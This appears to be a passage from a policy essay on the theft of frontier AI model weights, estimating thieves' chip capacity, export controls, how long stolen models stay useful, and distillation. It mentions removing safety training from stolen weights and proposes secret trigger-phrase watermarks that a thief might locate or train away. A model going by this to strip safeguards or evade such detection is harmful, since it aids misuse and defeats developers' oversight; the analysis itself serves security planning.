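If that is right, the most likely successful thief is a state or an insider working for one. That shortens the estimated time to get the model running, because attackers who can beat good security mostly have skilled engineers, and an insider may know how the inference code works. A lone criminal would find it harder both to steal the weights and to run the model.

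RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of 43 requirements, aims for that level by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take longest to arrange. How a developer could sell access to a model at SL5 is also unclear, since customers need a connection to the machines that run it. Thiergart lists as an open question whether inference could continue at that level at all.

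## Computing capacity as the limit on use

A stolen model needs chips to run on, much as the mortars of 1915 needed bombs. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies, which is a serious limit for some purposes but hardly matters for others.

### How many copies a thief can run

An AI chip works quickly only on numbers that are already in its own memory, so the whole model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips running it. They also need room for working data. As a language model reads and writes, it produces intermediate results for every token, and the software keeps them so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. The number of chips that each running copy needs, rounded up, is:

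chips per copy = (memory for weights + memory for working data) ÷ memory per chip

The number of copies a thief can run is then:

running copies = chips held ÷ chips per copy

Suppose a stolen model has 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each. Each running copy needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights and, say, another 250 for working data. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so each copy needs 16 chips, and a thief with 10,000 chips can run 625 copies.

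Storing the weights at half a byte each would shrink them to 1,000 gigabytes. A copy would then fit on eight chips, the usual number in one server, with 128 gigabytes left for working data. The thief could run 1,250 copies, but they would probably be a little less accurate.

### Many requests at once

Each copy can handle many requests at the same time. To produce a token, the chips have to read the weights out of memory, and with only one request this takes far longer than the arithmetic. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77 terabytes per second. Reading 2 terabytes of weights takes them 26 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 38 tokens per second. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which changes these figures but not the principle.)

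Once the chips have read a set of weights, they can apply it to many requests before reading the next set, which engineers call batching. If the working data comes to 0.1 megabytes per token, a 20,000-token conversation takes up 2 gigabytes, and 125 such conversations fit in the 250 gigabytes set aside. The chips also have to read the working data, so each round takes about 29 milliseconds instead of 26. But each round now produces 125 tokens instead of one, so the total rises from 38 tokens per second to about 4,300. Real systems are slower, partly because the chips spend time exchanging results.

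Long tasks reduce the benefit. An agent that has to keep track of 200,000 tokens of code and notes needs 20 gigabytes of working data, so a copy can run only 12 such agents at once.

### Three thieves

The table applies these figures to three imaginary thieves, each with an assumed number of chips. The criminal group uses the smaller version of the weights because the full version doesn't fit on one server.

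| Thief | H200 chips | Copies | Conversations at once | Long-task agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with one rented server | 8 | 1 | 64 | 6 |
| Company with a modest cluster | 512 | 32 | 4,000 | 384 |
| State with large data centres | 100,000 | 6,250 | 781,250 | 75,000 |

The criminal group's costs are low. A server costs about $17,000 a month, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. The company may pay nothing extra if it already has chips for running other models. The state nominally has the most chips, but private companies may own many of them and be using them for their own customers. The government would then have to buy time on those chips or order the owners to free some up.

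A thief without enough chips could also sell the file. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that other states might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, though he doubts that stolen weights have much financial value. A criminal group's lack of chips is therefore little reassurance if a buyer has enough.

### What one copy can do

A single copy is enough for someone who wants help with one attack. It could search a program for security flaws, write malware or advise someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer's service would normally refuse such requests, but as Thiergart points out, a thief can remove the safety training from stolen weights. This takes some further training and perhaps a few more rented servers for a short time. Even one conversation at 38 tokens per second produces over 3 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could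 read. One copy is also enough for fraud, since 64 simultaneous conversations would fully occupy a gang.

Mass surveillance needs more copies, but fewer than one might expect. A billion messages a day at 50 tokens each come to 50 billion tokens. At 4,300 tokens per second, a copy can process about 370 million tokens a day, so processing all the messages would take about 135 copies, or around 2,200 chips. A government would probably use a smaller, cheaper model for most of this and may not need a stolen model.

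Large teams of agents need many more chips. Ten thousand agents, each with 200,000 tokens in context, would need 834 copies of the model and over 13,000 chips. The company in the table could run fewer than 400 of these agents.

Automated AI research is probably the most demanding use. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast, and argues that a state could steal it to speed up its own research by the same amount. But human and AI researchers alike have to test their ideas by training models, which also takes chips. A thief with 100,000 chips who uses half to run AI researchers has only half left for experiments. If experiments were already limiting the pace of research, adding thousands of AI researchers might not help much. The stolen model would then speed up the thief's research less than it had sped up the developer's.

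### Chips in China and elsewhere

China is the obvious state to consider, because it has capable hackers and a large AI industry. Outsiders don't know exactly how many chips it has, partly because smugglers brought in many of them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. One per cent of them could run about 470 to 625 copies of the example model.

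Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships goods to, while China lists the country that made them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Some mismatch is normal, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary ones.

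Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of chip smuggling in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also draws on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells and outsiders can't easily check. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the smuggled chips could run thousands of copies of a stolen model.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, estimates that the computing capacity installed in the United States is about six times what Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. That gap is a serious disadvantage for Chinese firms in a race to train the best model, but a sixth of the American total is still an enormous amount of capacity for running one.

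Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly have much less computing capacity, though good public figures are scarce. Banerjee thinks Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. But an intelligence agency could run a few dozen copies of a model on 512 chips, far fewer than it takes to serve the public at a profit.

### Export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed part of the policy by replacing a presumption of refusal for the H200 and similar or weaker chips with case-by-case review.

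Few H200s had reached China by the summer. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". This is weak evidence that the controls were working, because Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that some approvals had gone through. The Chinese government was probably part of the reason exports were low, since Rhodium Group describes it as trying to make China self-reliant by doing without American chips.

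Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that sellers need a licence to export these chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but a subsidiary could still use chips that belonged to someone else. Morales (2026) describes in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* how ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did this through a Singapore subsidiary and a data centre in Norway. The B200 has more memory than the H200, so 2,000 of them could run about 150 copies of the example model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that an American agency was mapping such rentals, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

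A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in countries under American arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the number of these countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea, but describes the rule more narrowly, as covering data centres located there. Data centres that already provide this computing have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the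 government thinks buyers there are likely to pass them on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, enough to run 47 copies of the example model. ByteDance's chips in Norway total about six times the threshold. A thief who needs only a few copies could stay well below it.

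The same rule abolished a special export category for model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 and never enforced. The category's licensing requirement was unlikely to have stopped thieves in any case.

Chips seem to be getting harder for Chinese companies to obtain. A week before the rule came out, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Nvidia had also set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has since told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks have put loans for related data centres on hold. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them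 from abroad.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the American lead from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be from 5:1 to 17:1, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls will only make China self-reliant sooner. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Rhodium's range for 2030 suggests that Chinese production could undo much of the effect of strict enforcement.

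Halving China's capacity would make it harder to use a stolen model for AI research, because agents and experiments would compete for fewer chips, but it would do almost nothing to stop a Chinese agency from running a hundred copies. The controls are much better at limiting the number of copies than at preventing the use of stolen weights altogether.

### Keeping the theft secret

A thief with plenty of chips may still be unable to use them openly. If a company sold access to a stolen model, the developer could buy access and test it. Banerjee suggests that developers train a model to give a particular response whenever someone types a secret phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible phrases of ten tokens, so a thief couldn't find the right one by trying them all. But the thief, who has the weights, might find the phrase by examining them or weaken the response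 by training the model further.

A hidden phrase would also help to distinguish theft from distillation. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its style and even give that model's name when asked who made it, so a resemblance in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of theft. But a distilled model would probably not respond to the phrase, because nobody would have typed it while collecting the answers.

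Private use is much harder to detect. The developer can't send the secret phrase to a model inside an intelligence agency, so it can only examine the outputs it finds outside, such as malware or fraudulent emails. If the model is on sale, a paying customer could have produced the same text. If it is unreleased, unusually capable work might raise suspicion, but it wouldn't show which model was used.

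Secrecy probably restricts the company most, because it normally makes money by selling access and its employees might talk. A state can keep the model for its own use, and Banerjee thinks it would have good reason to, since being caught with a stolen American model would harm its foreign relations. The criminal group's server doesn't look unusual, because many legitimate customers rent servers to run open-weight models.

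### Chips compared with bombs

The supply of bombs limits how much a crew can fire a working mortar, just as the supply of chips limits how much someone can run a working model. But engineers can adapt a model to other chips, while a mortar crew couldn't adapt a bomb of the wrong size.

The biggest difference from mortar bombs is that chips can be used repeatedly. Troops with Japanese mortars at Gallipoli could not use them after running out of bombs until more arrived. A set of 16 chips generating 4,300 tokens a second can produce about 135 billion tokens in a year and continue after that, as long as it has electricity and nothing breaks. Chips already in China will keep working even if the United States never allows another sale.

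A thief can also rent chips for a week and give them back, which isn't possible with bombs. Some thieves may already have the chips. A company that serves a large model of its own can shut down some copies and, once its engineers have the software working, load the stolen model onto the same servers in minutes. The British had no stock of bombs for the mortar in 1914, because nobody had been making them for a weapon the army didn't yet have.

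A thief who already has enough chips would face no real equivalent of the long British wait for ammunition. The comparison fits better if the thief wants to run thousands of copies of the model and has to build data centres first, which can take a year or more.

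## How long stolen weights keep their value

If Woolwich had received a heavy minenwerfer in November 1914 and copied it, the copies would have been the best heavy mortars the British could make until June 1916, when British factories delivered the first comparable weapon, the 9.45-inch mortar. A two-month delay would have used up about a tenth of those 19 months. AI models go out of date much faster, so the same delay can use up a third or even all of a stolen model's useful life.

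Let L be the time from the theft until the thief would have had an equally good model anyway, and d the time it takes to put the stolen model to use. Then, roughly:

useful period = L − d

If L is six months, a thief who needs two months to get the model working has four months of use, and one who needs a week has nearly six. The table gives the useful period in months for other cases, with the minenwerfer for comparison.

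| L | d = 1 week | d = 2 months | d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 11.8 | 10 | 8 |
| 19 months (minenwerfer) | 18.8 | 17 | 15 |

A thief with the developer's code and suitable chips might be able to use the model within days or weeks, but one who had to build a data centre first would probably find the model out of date before the data centre was ready.

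The formula is crude because it treats the model as useless before d and fully useful afterwards, although even a badly configured model has some use. It fits models better than mortars in one respect. An army short of mortars would use old ones alongside new ones, as the British did with the coehorns, but an outdated model takes up chips that could be running a better one.

The formula also assumes that the thief's own research continues at its old speed, which may be badly wrong if the stolen model is good at AI research.

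### The pace of the leading models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Woolwich took 51 days to make its first mortars. At this pace, that many days are worth about 2 points:

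14 × 51 ÷ 365 ≈ 2

A two-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI gives a range of 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5, which put Anthropic in the lead in June 2026. Someone using a model 51 days out of date might not notice the difference on most tasks.

Progress has probably sped up since then. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's models going back to 2023. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's in-house version of the index, and Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. That is a gain of 9.5 points in less than six months, or more than 19 points a year.

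*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment with a similar result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside that autumn and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double Epoch AI's rate, 51 days of progress would amount to about 4 points.

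L depends on how fast the thief's own models improve. Faster progress at the developer doesn't shorten L by itself, because the stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A thief's own best model may be one the thief downloaded. Even criminals who have never trained a model can start from the best open-weight one, so L can't be longer than the time open-weight models take to catch up with the stolen one.

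Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so it depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on its first day, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind.

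Suppose someone had stolen Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic released it and needed two months to get it working properly. By Raschka's measure, the thief would have had about three days of use before anyone could download an equally good model.

Other estimates from 2026 are a little longer. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. It had found a lag of about three months the previous October, according to the list of its studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so the gap was not obviously closing. (Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, well above the long-run rate of 14, which may be another sign that progress has sped up.)

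The lag is longer for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute had found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in this area. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar result in October for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. L is therefore longer for a thief who wants to break into computers than for one who wants help with office work.

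All these figures look backwards, to when a closed model was as good as today's best open-weight one. L looks forwards, and the two can differ. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Firefox browser, has figures that show how. It compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones can. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they gained that much in about 4.4 months:

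log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4

But open-weight models have been doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate they would reach the level of today's best closed model in about 3.1 months, so L should be 3.1 months. This fast progress has been short and may not last, in which case L would be longer.

### Released and unreleased models

Banerjee's blog post on why anyone would steal weights draws on the same short lag. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a leading model's weights add little to what a buyer could download. A thief also couldn't make much money by selling access, because the developer has more chips and lower costs, and could release a better model in response. Anyone who just wants to use a released model can pay for it or steal somebody else's access.

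An open-weight model offers the same privacy and freedom from the developer's refusals as a stolen copy, since its users can strip out the safety training. Some open-weight models are already good enough to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

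Banerjee's argument is weaker for hacking, partly because the lag there is longer. A better model might also find flaws that the open-weight ones miss, and those flaws are most valuable before anyone else finds and fixes them. An intelligence agency could gain a lot from four months of finding such flaws, even if the model had no special value for anything else.

Banerjee expects an unreleased model to be worth much more, provided it speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's in-house index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That is about six months of progress at 14 points a year, or about three months at twice that rate. If open-weight models need another three months to match Fable 5.2, L for the internal model would be about six to nine months.

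Developers can also hold a lead for some time before outsiders learn of it. In September Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than any model it had released by early December. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the scores in his comparison before public ones did, so the lags he reports could understate how far ahead the developers are.

Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on protecting weights and on alignment research. Six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points at Epoch AI's long-run pace. That is a small loss if the delay prevents the theft of a model with an L of six months or more, although it isn't clear how much of the delay was for security.

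### When the stolen model speeds up research

Suppose that the stolen model, once it is running, makes the thief's research s times as fast. The work that would have taken the remaining L − d months now takes (L − d) ÷ s. The thief's own models then catch up with the stolen one after

d + (L − d) ÷ s

The table gives the result in months for an L of six months.

| Speed-up (s) | d = 1 week | d = 2 months |
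|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.3 times | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The stolen model is now the thief's best for a shorter time, because the thief's own models overtake it sooner. But L − d is a poor measure of what the theft was worth, because the thief keeps its head start after the stolen model becomes obsolete. With a fivefold speed-up and a d of one week, the thief has a home-made model of the same quality four and a half months earlier than it otherwise would, and can use that model to build the next one.

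Delay also matters more when the speed-up is large. A thief who needs two months instead of one week loses 1.4 months of progress at five times the speed, but only about 0.4 months at 1.3 times.

Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is a hypothetical figure for a future model. Mowshowitz reports METR's view that AI probably accounts for most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. If AI is responsible for a bit more than half of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast. A thief would gain less than that, since the thief's researchers presumably already use the best models they can get, and a thief short of chips for experiments would gain less still. For a theft in late 2026, a 1.3-fold speed-up is a more reasonable guess than a fivefold one.

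That guess may not hold for long. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems might be less than a year from improving themselves without human help. A model stolen in 2027 could have a much larger s than one stolen now.

### Data, methods and staff

Stolen weights give the thief one finished model. Building a better one takes training data, training methods and people who know how to use them, and the weights file contains none of these directly. Open-weight models suggest how much is missing. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable ones and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Anyone can run and adapt these models, but nobody outside the companies could repeat the training from what they published.

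Data may be the largest of the missing pieces. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and gave them mostly multiple-choice tests. Switching from the oldest data to the newest made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was tiny, with at most 10^19 operations per model, and could not include the companies' secret methods, so the ratio may be quite different for a leading model.

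Methods improve quickly too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two, so a thief with methods two years old would need roughly eight times the developer's computing to train a model as good as the stolen one.

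Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress now matters more than the size of the training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. So a rival with enough chips for an equally large training run could still get a much worse model. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data. Both views can be right because a company can use far more computing to work out how to train a model than it uses for the final run.

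Much of the know-how concerns the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training software rewards successful attempts. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text equally well after the first stage, but the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the second stage. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic runs thousands of the practice environments this stage requires. A stolen weight file would contain the effects of training in these environments but would not include the environments.

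Even a description of a developer's methods could help a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has other reasons to keep secrets, but this one is plausible, because an idea that halves the computing needed may take only a sentence to describe.

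That also makes the methods hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but the methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Employees can give them away in casual conversation or at a conference. The specialists in the study rated spying through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. A thief able to steal the weights may therefore get many of the methods too, as Banerjee suspects. Some staff may also be willing to change employers.

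The weights can reveal a little by themselves. They largely show the architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can expose some of the innovations used to create them. Banerjee suggests that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when asked. A reader replied that these secrets are probably not in the training data of current models, and that even a version without safety training might not reveal them. The reader was more hopeful about recovering the architecture and thought someone might work out part of the training data from the weights. Nobody outside the developers knows how much internal material their research models were trained on, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

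### Distillation

A company can gain some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The result is a substitute, like Woolwich's 4-inch mortar. The new model does some of the same jobs with different weights and often a different architecture.

Distillation takes longer than copying a file, because the company has to collect the original model's answers and train its own model on them, and the result is usually worse than the original. But the new model runs on software and chips the company already uses, so it avoids most of the set-up problems of a stolen model. The company also doesn't have to break in anywhere. The original model's developer can look for suspicious customers and close their accounts, though a determined company can open new ones.

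The method works only on models that the company can get answers from. That normally rules out unreleased models, which are also the ones Banerjee considers most worth stealing. A thief who stole an unreleased model could distil it for as long as they liked, because nobody could close their account. They would also see the model's score for every possible next token, whereas a paying customer normally sees little more than the chosen token. The new model would therefore learn more from each answer.

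The American government regards distillation as a serious problem. In September, its security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

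Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since American developers also use it, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The Americans object to Chinese companies training on answers from American models.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the first strengthens the American case for cutting off access and the second gives Chinese engineers more of the credit.

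The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. This could mean that Chinese engineers are very good, or that Amazon obeyed its competitors' terms of service and Moonshot did not. Chinese models' longer lag in hacking fits the American view slightly better, because developers' services refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer answers to collect. But Chinese companies may also have put less work into hacking.

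Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if the United States made its own companies slow down, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. This assumes that Chinese progress depends on American models and algorithms. If distillation is only a small part of that progress, a slowdown would mostly help China catch up.

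If distillation is keeping the lag, L, down to a few months, blocking distillation would make L longer, and a stolen model would stay ahead of the thief's own models for longer. American efforts to stop distillation could therefore make the weights more worth stealing.
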